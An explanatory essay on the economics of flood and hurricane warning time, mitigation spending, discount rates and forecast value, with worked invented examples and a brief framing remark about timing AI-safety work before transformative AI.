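# The Economics of Disaster Warning Time and Mitigation Spending, and What It Suggests for Preparing for Transformative AI

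## What do warning time, mitigation and response mean, and how is their value measured?

The economics of disasters compares what people spend to reduce the harm from floods, storms and earthquakes with the harm that the spending prevents. Much of it concerns when the money is spent. A town can build differently decades before a flood, act on a warning in the last hours before it, or pay for rescue and repair afterwards. Researchers have plotted how losses fall as warnings get longer, and have calculated how much protection built in advance saves per dollar spent. *Mitigation Saves* (National Institute of Building Sciences, 2020), for example, reports savings of $4 to $11 per dollar. These results rest on a few calculations, which we can show with an invented town of 200 houses on low ground beside a river. Its figures are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

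### One town, from years before to years after

Mitigation means lasting measures that reduce the damage from whatever disaster comes. Long before any particular flood, the town can lift its houses above the likely water level or forbid building on the lowest land. (In climate policy, the same word means cutting greenhouse gas emissions.) Preparedness means plans, training and stocks that make action faster or better once a warning or a disaster arrives. The town might have an evacuation plan, a shed full of sandbags and a yearly drill.

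Then heavy rain falls upstream, forecasters see the river rising, and the town gets a warning. Lead time is the time between when the warning reaches people who can act on it and when the harm begins. Forecasters sometimes count from the forecast instead, which gives a longer and less useful figure. Verkade and Werner (2011), in *Estimating the benefits of single value and probability forecasting for flood warning*, point out that producing a forecast, deciding whether to warn and sending out the warning all use up time that residents could have spent carrying furniture upstairs.

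Response is action during and just after the flood to save lives and limit damage, such as sending boats, running pumps and opening shelters. Recovery is the repair, rebuilding and compensation that follow, often for years.

The borders between these stages are blurry. In its official disaster terminology, the United Nations counts steps taken directly before a disaster as response, and accepts that response can extend into recovery, since temporary housing may remain in place long after a flood. It defines an early warning system as having four parts: knowledge of the risk, forecasting, communication, and preparedness to act. If one part fails, the whole system can fail. Because the definition includes preparedness, a budget line marked "warning" may contain a good deal of preparedness spending, which makes it hard to compare the returns on the two.

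### Expected annual damage

Suppose that only three sizes of flood can strike the town, and at most one in any year.

| Flood | Chance in any year | Damage | Chance × damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | $4 million | $400,000 |
| Medium | 2% | $20 million | $400,000 |
| Large | 0.5% | $40 million | $200,000 |

The last column adds up to $1 million, the town's expected annual damage. This is an average over a very long period. In seven years out of eight the town loses nothing, and in a very bad year it loses $40 million. The large flood does ten times the damage of the small one but contributes half as much to the total, because it is much rarer.

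Real rivers flood to every depth, so engineers replace the sum with an integral:

EAD = ∫ D(P) dP, from P = 0 to P = 1

Here P is the yearly chance that the water reaches at least a certain level, and D(P) is the damage at that level. Verkade and Werner build the curve of D(P) from three others: how often each rate of flow occurs, how high the river stands at that flow, and how much damage the water does at that height. Expected annual damage is the area under the D(P) curve.

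The area can be quite uncertain. Estimating the damage from even one flood takes a lot of work, so the curve is often drawn from only a few points. Rosbjerg (2024), in *Estimation of expected annual damage, EAD*, took five points from a Danish manual and measured the area in two ordinary ways. Adding up over probabilities and adding up over return periods (the average number of years between floods of a given size) gave 3.16 and 2.11 million kroner a year. Rosbjerg's preferred method, which also extends the curve to floods rarer than any in the data, gave between 3.6 and 3.8 million. Engineers using the same data could therefore get estimates that differ by half or more.

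### The benefit-cost ratio and the discount rate

Suppose the town raises all 200 houses at $75,000 each, for a total of $15 million. The raised houses have no damage in the small and medium floods and half as much damage as before in the large one. Expected annual damage drops from $1 million to $100,000, so raising the houses avoids an expected $900,000 of damage a year.

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which pays for many such projects, does the same subtraction. The town's example counts only damage, but FEMA's training manual *The Benefit-Cost Model* (2019) also includes temporary housing and interrupted services among the avoided losses. It values a day without electricity at $148 per person and leaves out changes in regional income and employment.

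How long will the benefit last? The standard lifetime for raising a house, according to *How do I determine Project Useful Life?*, a guidance sheet on the Massachusetts government's website, is 30 years, or up to 50 with documentation. Thirty years of avoided losses come to $27 million, which is 1.8 times the cost. But most of that money arrives late, and economists count a later dollar for less than a dollar today, partly because today's dollar could earn a return elsewhere in the meantime. The discount rate sets how much less. For a yearly benefit B, a rate r and a lifetime of n years, the present value is

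B × [1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ] / r

and the benefit-cost ratio is this present value divided by the cost. For the town it comes out as follows.

| Discount rate | 30-year lifetime | 50-year lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.80 | 3.00 |
| 3.1% | 1.16 | 1.51 |
| 7% | 0.74 | 0.83 |

The two positive rates come from recent American policy. FEMA's guidance page, *Benefit-Cost Analysis*, explains that a project needs a benefit-cost ratio of at least 1.0, and that the White House budget office had set the rate at 3.1 per cent in November 2023. On April 8, 2025 the budget office revoked that change and restored the 7 per cent rate from 1992. The rate was still 7 per cent in April 2026, according to a webinar by the consultancy Tidal Basin (2026). The town's plan would have qualified in March 2025 but failed in May because of the change in rate alone.

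The National Institute of Building Sciences lists as an open question whether a 7 per cent discount rate makes "economic and ethical sense". At that rate, a dollar of damage avoided in the thirtieth year counts as 13 cents, against 40 cents at 3.1 per cent. High rates reduce the measured value of durable measures most. Extending a measure's life by twenty years adds 0.35 to the town's ratio at 3.1 per cent, but only 0.08 at 7 per cent. The rate matters much less for acting on a warning, where the cost and the saving fall in the same week. A high discount rate therefore biases any comparison towards warning and response and away from mitigation, regardless of how well either works.

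### Deaths

To include deaths in the same sum, analysts use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount that policy analysis assigns to preventing one expected death, not the price of a particular person. They estimate it from how people trade money against small risks. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) gives job choices and consumer purchases as examples. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept $1,420 less a year for a job with a yearly risk of death that is lower by 1 in 10,000. On average, one fewer of them dies each year, and together they give up $14.2 million, which is the value of a statistical life in this example.

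The $14.2 million figure is the current value in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), for a base year of 2025. Other agencies use different values. FEMA's 2019 manual uses $6.9 million, while the transport department's value for that year was $10.9 million. FEMA has since updated its value to a base year of 2022, according to its *Standard Economic Value Methodology Report* (2023).

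The value placed on a life can decide whether a project passes. Suppose the large flood would drown five people and raising the houses would save them all. At a yearly flood chance of 0.5 per cent, raising the houses prevents 0.025 expected deaths a year, worth $355,000 at the transport department's current value. Including this benefit raises the town's benefit-cost ratio at a 7 per cent discount rate from 0.74 to 1.04, so the plan passes. With FEMA's older value of $6.9 million per life, the ratio reaches only 0.89 and the plan fails.

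FEMA would probably not count those five lives. Its manual limits the benefit of lives saved to projects such as tornado shelters and earthquake strengthening, because those hazards give little or no warning, or because emergency staff have to stay behind. For floods, FEMA implicitly assumes that a warning gets everyone else out. If that's right, those lives are already a benefit of the warning system, and an analyst who also credits them to the raised houses counts them twice.

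Some agencies do not assign a money value to certain benefits, which excludes those benefits from a benefit-cost ratio. Feldscher (2026), in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*, reported that the US Environmental Protection Agency would stop calculating the economic benefits to health when it sets air pollution limits.

### Average and marginal return

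At 3.1 per cent, raising all 200 houses returns $1.16 per dollar. Suppose half of the damage prevented is in the 50 lowest houses. Raising those 50 returns $2.32 per dollar, and raising the other 150 returns 77 cents. The average return on the whole project is above $1 per dollar, but the marginal return, meaning the return on the next dollar once the lowest houses are up, is below it. The town should therefore raise only the 50 lowest houses. At 7 per cent, the full project returns less than it costs, but raising those 50 alone would still return $1.49 per dollar.

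FEMA advises applicants in its manual that combining buildings into one project is often a good way to improve the benefit-cost ratio, since a building with a very high ratio can offset one with a low ratio. This can help win a grant, but it obscures where the money does the most good. When the National Institute of Building Sciences studied houses built to exceed the building code, it used a marginal test to find the strictest standard at which the last added step still paid for itself, which it calls the "incrementally efficient maximum". Its ratio for new hurricane-resistant houses, about 5 to 1, is still an average over all the steps up to that point. The last step need only return a little more than a dollar per dollar spent, so the 5 is not an estimate of what one more dollar would earn.

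### Modelled and measured estimates

The town's figures so far are all modelled estimates, which predict savings from simulated future floods. So are most of the well-known ratios. The National Institute of Building Sciences estimates that $27 billion of federal grants saves $160 billion, mostly in damage that future disasters would otherwise do. FEMA lets some applicants skip the local calculation and use a standard benefit per building. For a raised house in a mapped flood zone, FEMA set this at $228,000, a figure it has since revised. The benefit calculated from the town's own floods, at the same 3.1 per cent discount rate, is about $87,000 a house, so even an accurate national average can be far off for a particular place.

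A measured estimate starts from losses that occurred, for example by comparing raised and unraised houses after a flood. It needs no assumption about how deep water damages a wall, but it does need floods and two groups of houses that are otherwise alike. A single case can show that elevation can work, but it is little evidence of the average return. For example, the National Institute of Building Sciences describes a house in Gilchrist, Texas, that met the elevation rules and survived Hurricane Ike in 2008, while neighbours in houses that did not comply lost everything.

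The bigger problem is that measured savings depend on luck. Over the 30-year life of the town's raised houses, there is a 47 per cent chance that neither the medium nor the large flood comes. In that case the town will probably have about three small floods and save about $12 million, less than the $15 million it spent, even though the expected saving before discounting was $27 million. An auditor looking only at what happened would call the project a waste, but would call it a success in a town that had the large flood early. Measured estimates become reliable only when they pool many places or many years.

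### When to act on a warning

Acting on a warning also costs money, and the flood may not come. Suppose the town's response costs $500,000 each time, in lost working hours, overtime and transport, and prevents $2.5 million of damage if the flood arrives. That $2.5 million is the avoidable loss. It is less than a perfect response would save, because some people are away, ignore the warning or do the wrong thing. Verkade and Werner, working from British government targets, assume that the response achieves about half of the potential saving.

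The cost-loss ratio is the cost of acting divided by the avoidable loss, here 0.2. The rule that goes with it takes one line to derive. Acting costs C for certain. Not acting costs the avoidable loss L with probability P. (The damage that no response could prevent is the same either way and cancels.) Acting is cheaper on average when C < P × L, that is, when

P > C / L

So the town should respond whenever the chance of a flood is above 20 per cent, which means it should often respond to floods that probably won't happen. A household that can move its car for almost nothing should act on a much smaller chance, and a factory with an expensive shutdown should wait for a larger one. This is a good reason for forecasters to publish probabilities instead of a yes or no.

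The same arithmetic can account for false alarms. The town can expect ten floods in 80 years. With no warnings, it would lose $25 million in avoidable damage (10 × $2.5 million). With perfect forecasts, it would pay only for ten responses, or $5 million. Suppose the real forecasters catch eight floods, miss two and raise twelve false alarms. The town then pays $10 million for twenty responses and loses $5 million in the two missed floods, for a total of $15 million. This is halfway between the totals for no warnings and perfect forecasts, so the system scores 0.5 on the scale that Verkade and Werner call relative economic value. The system would become worthless at 32 false alarms, when a flood would follow only one warning in five, the same 20 per cent as in the rule.

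Like expected annual damage, the cost-loss rule uses averages. It suits a town that will face the same decision many times and can survive guessing wrong on some of them.

People who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) must also decide how much effort to devote before a clear warning and how much after it, but they have no equivalent of flood records to guide them. Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society would be at least as large as that of the industrial revolution. Crunch time is the last months or years before transformative AI, when people who work on AI safety expect decisions about its safety to matter most.

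## Why does more warning time reduce losses, and why does the gain level off?

A warning reduces losses only if people act on it, such as by driving the car to high ground, carrying the television upstairs or getting out of the house. *Economic Value of Flood Forecasts and Early Warning Systems* (2024), a research review, therefore values a forecast only by how much it improves decisions. With more time people can do more, but they run out of things worth moving. Earlier warnings are also wrong more often. The best time to warn therefore tends to be well before the last minute but somewhat later than the earliest possible moment.

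### From the first rain to the last sandbag

A warning passes through six steps. Instruments detect the rain or the rising river, forecasters work out what the river will do, an official decides whether to warn, the message goes out, people understand that it applies to them, and they act. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Hydrologic Aspects of Flood Warning* (1996), a guidance letter for the agency's own planners, the time available is a subtraction:

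warning time = maximum potential warning time − recognition time

The maximum potential warning time runs from the start of the storm to when the river reaches flood level. The recognition time is the total time taken to observe the storm, collect the data, prepare the forecast and send out the warning.

Observation always takes some time, because forecasters need to see enough rain to tell a dangerous storm from an ordinary one. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers suggests allowing 15 to 25 per cent of the catchment's time of concentration for this, which is roughly how long rain from the far edge of the catchment takes to reach the gauge. On the White Cart Water, a small river that runs into Glasgow, the time of concentration is about three hours, so observation takes 27 to 45 minutes.

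Suppose, with invented figures, that a river floods six hours after the rain starts. Forecasters watch for 45 minutes, then take 15 minutes to collect readings and 30 to run their model. The duty officer hesitates for half an hour, and the message takes an hour to reach most homes. By then, three of the six hours have passed. If residents spend another 40 minutes phoning neighbours and looking at the river, they have two hours and 20 minutes left to move their belongings. Saving a minute at any step gives them another minute to act. Carsell, Pingel and Ford (2004) explain the benefit of faster data collection, notification and decisions this way in *Quantifying the Benefit of a Flood Warning System*.

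Some people also drop out at each step between the forecast and the response, so a better forecast prevents little damage where few people act on it. The British method in *Development of economic appraisal methods for flood management and coastal erosion protection* estimates the damage avoided by multiplying the damage that people could avoid by four factors, which are the shares of people who get the warning in time, are available to respond, do respond, and respond effectively. If each share is 84 per cent, a town avoids half of the damage it could, which is the target that Verkade and Werner adopted. If each is 70 per cent, it avoids about a quarter.

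Officials also have to believe the forecast. Johnson, Cifelli and White (2015), in *Benefits of an Advanced Quantitative Precipitation Information System*, describe a flash flood on California's Pescadero Creek in February 1998. Forecasters issued an unusually early warning, and county emergency managers trusted it enough to station rescue crews at a safe spot near the mouth of the creek. Several hours later the flood washed out roads and bridges. The crews used inflatable boats to rescue 129 people, and one resident died. If the managers had waited for proof, the roads might have been washed out before they sent the crews.

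### The Day curve

The Day curve, an early and still common estimate of the benefit of each hour of warning, plots hours of flood warning against the percentage of damage that people prevent. The values below are readings from the curve by Johnson and colleagues and by the National Hydrologic Warning Council, an American association, in a report on the US Geological Survey (USGS) website.

| Warning time | Damage prevented | Gain per extra hour since the row above |
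|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 0% | – |
| 4 hours | about 10% | 2.5 points |
| 12 hours | 22–23% | 1.5 points |
| 24 hours | about 30% | 0.6 points |

The curve is named after Harold Day, an engineer who simulated floods in the Susquehanna river basin of New York, Pennsylvania and Maryland. In *Flood Warning Benefit Evaluation* (1970), Day started with Army Corps tables that list, item by item, the damage to each type of home at each water depth. He then lowered the damage figures for items that a household could have moved. The simulated families saved everything movable with more than 24 hours of warning, but only part of it with 12 to 24 hours.

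Without any warning, homes in the basin would lose $3.04 million in an average year. The longer warning prevented $918,000 of this, or 30 per cent, and required household effort valued at $173,000. The shorter one prevented $678,000, or 22 per cent, and required effort valued at $128,000. These percentages are close to the curve's values at 24 and 12 hours.

Day put the reducible damage at about a third of the total. The share is this low because so much of a house can't be moved. In one worksheet, a one-storey house with a basement and three feet of water above the first floor had $14,655 in damage, including $6,750 to the shell of the building and $875 to the heating and air conditioning. Residents can't move these out of the water, even with a week's warning instead of a day's. Sandbags, plastic sheets and a pump could protect some of the structure, and in the simulation they raised the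 saving to 39 per cent of damage. But they cost $910,000 a year to save $1.2 million, a much worse return than moving the furniture.

The simulation generously assumes that every household gets the warning and acts on it, and that the forecast is always right. It covers only urban homes, leaving out shops, factories, cars and deaths. Day estimated the cost of moving furniture from guesses about hours of labour, without field data. Day also ran the simulation for four cities with a weaker response, in which between a quarter and three-quarters of owners acted, depending on how low their homes lay. The yearly saving in Milton, Pennsylvania, fell from $11,000 to $6,800.

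The evidence for short warnings is also weak. According to Day's abstract, 6 to 12 hours of action time prevents at least two-thirds of the reducible damage, but none of the simulated warnings was shorter than 12 hours. The steep early part of the curve, where an extra hour seems to matter most, must therefore come from other work or from interpolation.

An average curve also hides large differences between places. Along Paxton Creek in Harrisburg, where most homes lie far below the level of the record flood, moving belongings prevented half the damage. In Carbondale it prevented almost none and cost $3,000 a year. Floods there mostly seep into basements, and residents had already mitigated that risk by permanently moving many of their belongings out, so a warning could prevent little further damage.

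The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers recommended using the curve to check the savings claimed by planners who wanted money for a warning system. A planner would estimate the savings from the actions that residents could take, then compare the total with the maximum on the curve. If a planner claimed that 12 hours of warning would prevent 40 per cent of the damage, for example, the estimate would look too high because the curve's maximum for 12 hours is 23 per cent. The Corps added that the curve was generic and that planners should draw one for their own site if they could.

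This is a sensible use of the curve, because a simulation in which everybody responds gives something like an upper limit. Others have used the curve as a prediction. The National Hydrologic Warning Council relied on it and similar methods when it valued American river forecasts at $1.6 billion a year. Johnson and colleagues report criticism that the curve is too optimistic and not fitted to particular floodplains. They also give lower figures from Carsell's method for the contents of homes under five feet of water: 8 per cent with 12 hours' warning and 13 per cent with 24. Those figures don't allow for people who don't hear the warning or don't respond. Surveys of flooded households are a better test than either simulation, because they record what people saved in real floods.

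In all of these estimates, the gain per hour shrinks as warning time increases, though the total gain differs. The reason is mostly practical. According to Johnson and colleagues, people with less than 18 hours can usually save only valuable things such as cars, equipment and major appliances. With more time, they can build temporary levees and lay sandbags, which is slow work.

### Earlier forecasts are less certain

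Earlier warnings tend to be less accurate. If they were equally accurate, more warning time would never hurt. As the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers points out, a forecaster who checks the river half an hour before it floods will be right but of little use. One who forecasts tomorrow's flood on a small stream gives people plenty of time but will probably be wrong. Faster equipment eases the problem without removing it, since forecasters can use the time saved either to warn residents earlier or to wait for better information.

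Two Corps engineers, Dotson and Peters (1990), measured this trade-off on a very small stream, Beaver Creek in Nebraska. Their paper, *Hydrologic Aspects of Flood Warning*, has the same title as the later guidance letter. They used 29 years of records, during which the creek flooded 16 times at a downstream gauge. They imagined an alarm at an upstream gauge that would go off whenever the flow there passed a chosen threshold, and counted what would have happened.

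With the threshold at 200 cubic feet per second, the alarm would have gone off 45 times and caught all 16 floods, but only 36 per cent of the warnings would have been correct. It would have given at least half an hour's notice of 11 floods, and for two it would have sounded only after the flooding began. Raising the threshold to about 350 would have made 70 per cent of warnings correct, but only about half of the floods would have come with that much notice. At 400, according to the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' summary, more than 80 per cent of warnings would have been correct, and about 40 per cent of floods would have come with at least half an hour's notice.

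Dotson and Peters considered even the middle setting far from adequate. Better instruments could improve both numbers, but on any given system, operators can improve one only by worsening the other. The same problem arises on shorter timescales with other hazards, including tornadoes and earthquakes. The benefit of longer tornado warnings seems to level off at around 15 minutes, and operators of earthquake alerts must choose how much expected shaking should trigger a message.

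### The best lead time on the White Cart Water

The Beaver Creek example shows the trade-off but doesn't measure it in money. Verkade and Werner did that for the White Cart Water, which floods homes in southern Glasgow. They estimated the expected annual damage without warnings at about £395,000. They then calculated how much a perfect forecast would save at each lead time from one to six hours, using Carsell's estimates of which household goods people can rescue in that time. They assumed that the building itself could not be saved.

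Next they measured how good the forecasts were. They ran the river model over almost 11 past years, with four forecasts a day, and compared the results with the recorded water levels. A hit is a warning followed by a flood, and a miss is a flood without a warning. Their method combines these counts with the cost-loss ratio, and simplifies to

net yearly saving = S × [h − r(h + f)] / (h + m)

where S is the damage avoided with perfect forecasts, before the cost of responding, r is the cost-loss ratio, and h, m and f are the numbers of hits, misses and false alarms. Each hit earns a saving, while every warning, right or wrong, costs r times as much. The last two columns of the table apply this formula to their counts.

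| Lead time | Avoided with perfect forecasts (S) | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Net saving, r = 0.2 | Net saving, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | £7,800 | 10 | 2 | 0 | £5,200 | £700 |
| 2 hours | £10,100 | 10 | 4 | 2 | £5,500 | −£600 |
| 3 hours | £10,600 | 6 | 9 | 2 | £3,100 | −£800 |
| 4 hours | £35,200 | 7 | 7 | 2 | £13,100 | −£2,800 |
| 5 hours | £44,800 | 8 | 6 | 2 | £19,200 | −£3,200 |
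| 6 hours | £44,800 | 6 | 9 | 3 | £12,500 | −£6,300 |

With perfect forecasts, five hours of warning saves 11 per cent of the expected damage, and a sixth hour adds nothing. With real forecasts, the sixth hour does harm because it brings more misses and false alarms without letting people save any more furniture. Verkade and Werner found that five hours was best for anyone with a cost-loss ratio up to about 0.8. For people with higher ratios, whose response costs nearly as much as it saves, one hour was best because there were no false alarms at that range. At any longer lead time, they would have been better off without a warning system.

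The saving rises unevenly, more than tripling between three and four hours of warning, when households have time to rescue more kinds of goods. Scotland's environment agency must by law give at least three hours' notice on this river, so households that get only the legal minimum miss the hour that would save them the most.

The forecasts described so far are deterministic, meaning they predict a single water level and trigger a warning if it exceeds flood level. Verkade and Werner also tested probabilistic forecasts, which give the chance of a flood. They used the model's past errors to turn each single prediction into a range of possible levels, and let each user act at whatever probability suited their cost-loss ratio.

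The probabilistic version did better at every lead time. At three hours, the deterministic system had 6 hits, 9 misses and 2 false alarms, exactly the same as warning whenever the chance of a flood is at least 70 per cent. For someone with a cost-loss ratio of 0.2, that threshold is much too high. Warning at 20 per cent would have given 13 hits, 2 misses and 7 false alarms, and a net saving of about £6,300 a year instead of £3,100. The river and the model are the same in both cases, so the gain comes from the choice of threshold.

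Verkade and Werner concede that a deterministic system might do as well as a probabilistic one if its operators issued warnings when the predicted water level was somewhat below flood level. The comparison also favours the probabilistic forecasts a little, because it uses the warning threshold that turned out best for each user over the same 11 years. A real user has to choose a threshold in advance, and needs to know their cost-loss ratio to choose it.

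I would trust the method more than the five hours.

The counts are small, and the three-hour forecasts score worse than the five-hour ones, which is probably chance. Verkade and Werner also ran the model on observed rainfall, whereas a working forecaster would have only predicted rainfall. This makes the longer lead times look more accurate than they would be, especially on a river that responds within three hours, so the best lead time may well be shorter than they found. *Estimating the benefits of probabilistic flood warning systems* (Verkade and Werner, 2011), a conference abstract from the same year, had reported that deterministic warnings on this river paid only at lead times of three hours or more, whereas in the full paper they pay from one hour. The full paper also treats the time needed to decide on and deliver a warning as negligible, and leaves out deaths and injuries.

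### An invented example

An example with invented figures shows where the best lead time comes from. Suppose a flood would do $10 million of damage and acting on a warning costs $0.5 million, however early the warning comes. An earlier warning can prevent more of the damage, but the flood is less likely to arrive as forecast.

| Lead time | Avoidable share | Chance the flood comes | Expected damage avoided | Net saving per warning |
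|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5% | 95% | $0.475 million | −$0.025 million |
| 6 hours | 20% | 90% | $1.80 million | $1.30 million |
| 12 hours | 28% | 80% | $2.24 million | $1.74 million |
| 24 hours | 33% | 65% | $2.145 million | $1.645 million |
| 48 hours | 35% | 45% | $1.575 million | $1.075 million |

The net saving per warning peaks at $1.74 million with 12 hours' notice. Going from 6 to 12 hours raises the share of losses that can be avoided by 40 per cent and lowers the chance that a flood follows by only 11 per cent. Going from 12 to 24 hours raises the share by 18 per cent but lowers the chance by 19 per cent, so the expected saving starts to fall. Acting on 48-hour warnings is still well worth it, although more than half of them are false alarms. One-hour warnings are nearly always right but lose money because they leave so little time to act.

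The table leaves out missed floods, which can change which lead time is better. It also shows savings per warning rather than per flood, and a less accurate system sends more warnings for each flood it catches. Suppose ten floods come and both systems catch them all. With 12 hours' notice, the town acts on 12.5 warnings and saves a net $21.8 million. With 24 hours' notice, it acts on about 15.4 warnings and saves a net $25.3 million, so the earlier warning is better. But if the 24-hour forecasts miss two of the ten floods, their net savings drop to $20.2 million, and 12 hours is better. Even with no misses, 12 hours is better if acting costs $2 million each time, because the extra false alarms become too expensive. Verkade and Werner found the same dependence on the cost-loss ratio in Glasgow.

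The example also assumes that acting costs the same at every lead time, but a factory that closes two days early loses more than one that closes six hours early. It assumes that people keep responding after false alarms. It also counts only property losses, although a town might accept a lot of wasted spending on sandbags for a better chance of getting everyone out.

Finally, the town in the example gets a single warning and must act fully or not at all. Real flood services often work in phases, from more frequent forecasts up to evacuation. Suppose the town spends $0.1 million on cheap steps at 24 hours, such as calling in staff and moving vehicles, and the other $0.4 million only if the forecast still holds at 12 hours. If starting early keeps the avoidable share at 33 per cent, and no floods are missed, the town's net gain over the ten floods is $26.5 million. This is more than it would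 gain by acting fully at either time, because it starts early but delays most of the spending until the forecast has improved.

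## How much do better hurricane forecasts save?

The estimates for Glasgow and Nebraska are each based on one small river, but hurricanes damage so many places at once that economists can look for the effect of better forecasts directly in the losses. In *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts* (2024, last revised February 2026), Molina and Rudik did this for the United States and found that faster progress in forecasting since 2007 has cut the total cost of hurricanes by 19 per cent, or about $2 billion per storm.

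This is the value of a more accurate forecast at a fixed time before the storm arrives, not of extra hours of warning. Most of what researchers know about extra hours comes from models of evacuation decisions.

### Thirty-one hurricanes, county by county

Molina and Rudik studied all 31 hurricanes that reached the mainland United States between 2005 and 2022. These storms caused $377 billion of damage, more than 70 per cent of the country's direct property damage from all environmental hazards in those years. The data contain 95,263 observations, each covering one county in one hurricane, though most of these counties had little wind.

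For each hurricane, Molina and Rudik needed to know what forecasters had expected. The US National Hurricane Center publishes a best guess of the storm's track and maximum wind. It also uses its errors from the previous five years to generate 1,000 alternative tracks and wind speeds. Molina and Rudik ran all 1,000 through a model that maps the wind around a hurricane, which gave them an expected wind speed for each county and a measure of how uncertain it was. They averaged the forecasts made one, two and three days before landfall.

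Federal spending on emergency protection is higher where stronger winds are forecast, which suggests that people act on the forecasts. FEMA pays for measures such as evacuations, temporary levees and generators. Before Hurricane Irma in 2017, for example, it awarded Miami-Dade County over $13 million, which covered more than 9,500 hours of police overtime. Counties with a forecast above 30 metres per second (67 mph) received $36 million more than counties with almost no wind in the forecast, while those with a forecast of 20 to 25 metres per second received only $4 million more.

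Molina and Rudik then compared counties that had similar actual wind and rain but different forecast errors, to see how those errors affect damage. Strong winds do more damage and are also harder to forecast, so without this comparison, errors would appear to increase damage even if nobody ever prepared. When the actual weather is the same, a forecast can affect damage only through what people do in response.

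A county's damage was $47 million higher when the forecast wind speed was 4 to 6 metres per second too low than when the forecast was accurate. When the forecast was 8 to 10 metres per second too low, an error of one or two categories on the usual five-point hurricane scale, damage was about $220 million higher, or around $5,600 per resident. Federal recovery spending rose by another $20 million. Errors this large make up only 1.7 per cent of observations. In their appendix, Molina and Rudik report that each metre per second of underestimate costs about $69 million in a county with hurricane-force winds and has no detectable cost elsewhere.

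Damage was slightly lower when forecasts were too high. This doesn't mean forecasters should exaggerate, because the damage figures leave out the cost of unnecessary preparation and any loss of trust. About 18 per cent of federal spending on protection went to counties where the wind stayed below 20 metres per second and probably did little harm.

### Valuing a forecast without seeing the preparations

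Ideally, an economist would value a better forecast by adding up damage and the cost of all preparations, but nobody records how many families boarded up their windows or drove inland. Molina and Rudik found a way to do without this information, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose the same wind strikes three identical counties that had different forecasts, and that counties with higher forecasts spent more on protection.

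| Forecast | Protection | Damage | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 metres per second too low | $60 million | $360 million | $420 million |
| Correct | $100 million | $300 million | $400 million |
| 10 metres per second too high | $140 million | $280 million | $420 million |

A wrong forecast in either direction raises the total cost by $20 million. A researcher who can see only the damage column can still find this figure. Average damage in the two counties with wrong forecasts is $320 million, $20 million more than in the county with the correct forecast. This works because one county spent $40 million too much on protection and the other spent $40 million too little, so their average protection spending equals that of the county with the correct forecast.

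Squaring the error counts equal misses in either direction the same, so a regression of damage on squared error would recover the $20 million, as a coefficient of $0.2 million per unit of squared error (20 divided by 10²).

The example works because spending rises in a straight line with the forecast. Molina and Rudik's proof assumes instead that people choose the protection that minimises its cost plus the expected damage. At that point, one more dollar of protection prevents one dollar of expected damage, so small changes in protection leave the total cost the same and drop out of the calculation. If forecast errors also follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the formula is

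value of a small improvement = 2σβ × (reduction in σ)

where β is the extra loss per unit of squared error. In counties with hurricane-force winds, they estimated β at about $5.5 million, counting both damage and federal recovery spending. At the average σ of 1.4 metres per second, better forecasts are then worth about $15 million per county and storm for each metre per second by which σ falls. Since the formula multiplies by σ, each further gain in accuracy is worth less as forecasts get better.

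The weakest assumption is that people prepare optimally. A fully insured household has less reason to protect its home. If many households protect too little, the protection costs no longer cancel, and the formula's estimate could be too high or too low. The proof also requires many outcomes of the same forecast, but each hurricane happens only once, so Molina and Rudik had to pool different counties and storms. They got smaller but broadly similar estimates with a modified method, for which they prove that pooling works.

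### Two billion dollars per hurricane

The hurricanes of 2004 and 2005 killed at least 5,200 people and did $229 billion of damage. In response, the US government set up the Hurricane Forecast Improvement Project in 2007, which aimed to halve errors in forecasts of track and wind speed within ten years. Track forecasts had been improving for decades, but the average error in wind forecasts had been falling by only about 0.4 per cent a year. Since 2007 it has fallen by about 3 per cent a year.

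For each of the 26 hurricanes after 2007, Molina and Rudik worked out how uncertain the forecast would have been if the old rate of progress had continued, and used their formula to value the difference. They found that the better forecasts saved 19 per cent, or $2 billion per hurricane, after allowing for the cost of protection. The saving from one average hurricane is about twice the National Weather Service's 2015 budget and eight times the roughly $250 million that the improvement programme spent from 2009 to 2019.

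Over 26 storms, the saving comes to about $52 billion, or around 200 times the programme's spending. This is not the programme's benefit-cost ratio, because the $250 million excludes some of the cost of the better satellites, aircraft observations and computer models that contributed, and some of the faster progress might have happened without the programme. The 200-fold figure is also an average return, which may differ from the return on further spending. Molina and Rudik estimate what a little more accuracy would be worth today, but not what it would cost to achieve.

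The $2 billion estimate is uncertain. The margin of error on β alone gives a range of about $0.8 billion to $3.2 billion. The estimate also depends on which storms are in the sample. *The Value of Improving Hurricane Forecasts* (2024), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of an earlier version, reported savings of $5 billion per hurricane. That version covered only 18 especially strong or costly storms, while the revision includes weak ones that did little damage.

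The damage records are rough too. They come from a national database that dates losses only by month, and poorer counties may underreport their losses. In Molina and Rudik's list of storms, Gustav and Ike, which both struck in September 2008, have the same damage, $21.26 billion. Three other pairs of storms that struck in the same month also have identical totals. It seems that the database doesn't separate the losses from these storms. If so, about $40 billion of the $377 billion is counted twice, and the relationship between a storm's forecast and its damage is harder to measure.

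FEMA's spending records don't show when the work took place, so some of what Molina and Rudik treat as protection before landfall may be search and rescue afterwards, which would make spending seem to respond to the forecast when it responded to the storm. They controlled for the actual wind and rain to test this, and the results hardly changed. The problem affects only the evidence that agencies respond to forecasts, because the $2 billion figure doesn't depend on observed protective spending.

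The estimate includes deaths, valued at $9.39 million each, but leaves out injuries and deaths that follow months or years later. It also covers only wind forecasts, although flooding does about 60 per cent of hurricane damage. Better forecasts of the storm surge, the seawater a hurricane pushes ashore, might save a good deal more.

### How much time an evacuation needs

Molina and Rudik averaged the forecasts over three days, so we can't tell from their results whether a good forecast is worth more on the first day than on the last. The difference matters a lot to an official deciding whether to evacuate a city, though perhaps little to a household buying plywood.

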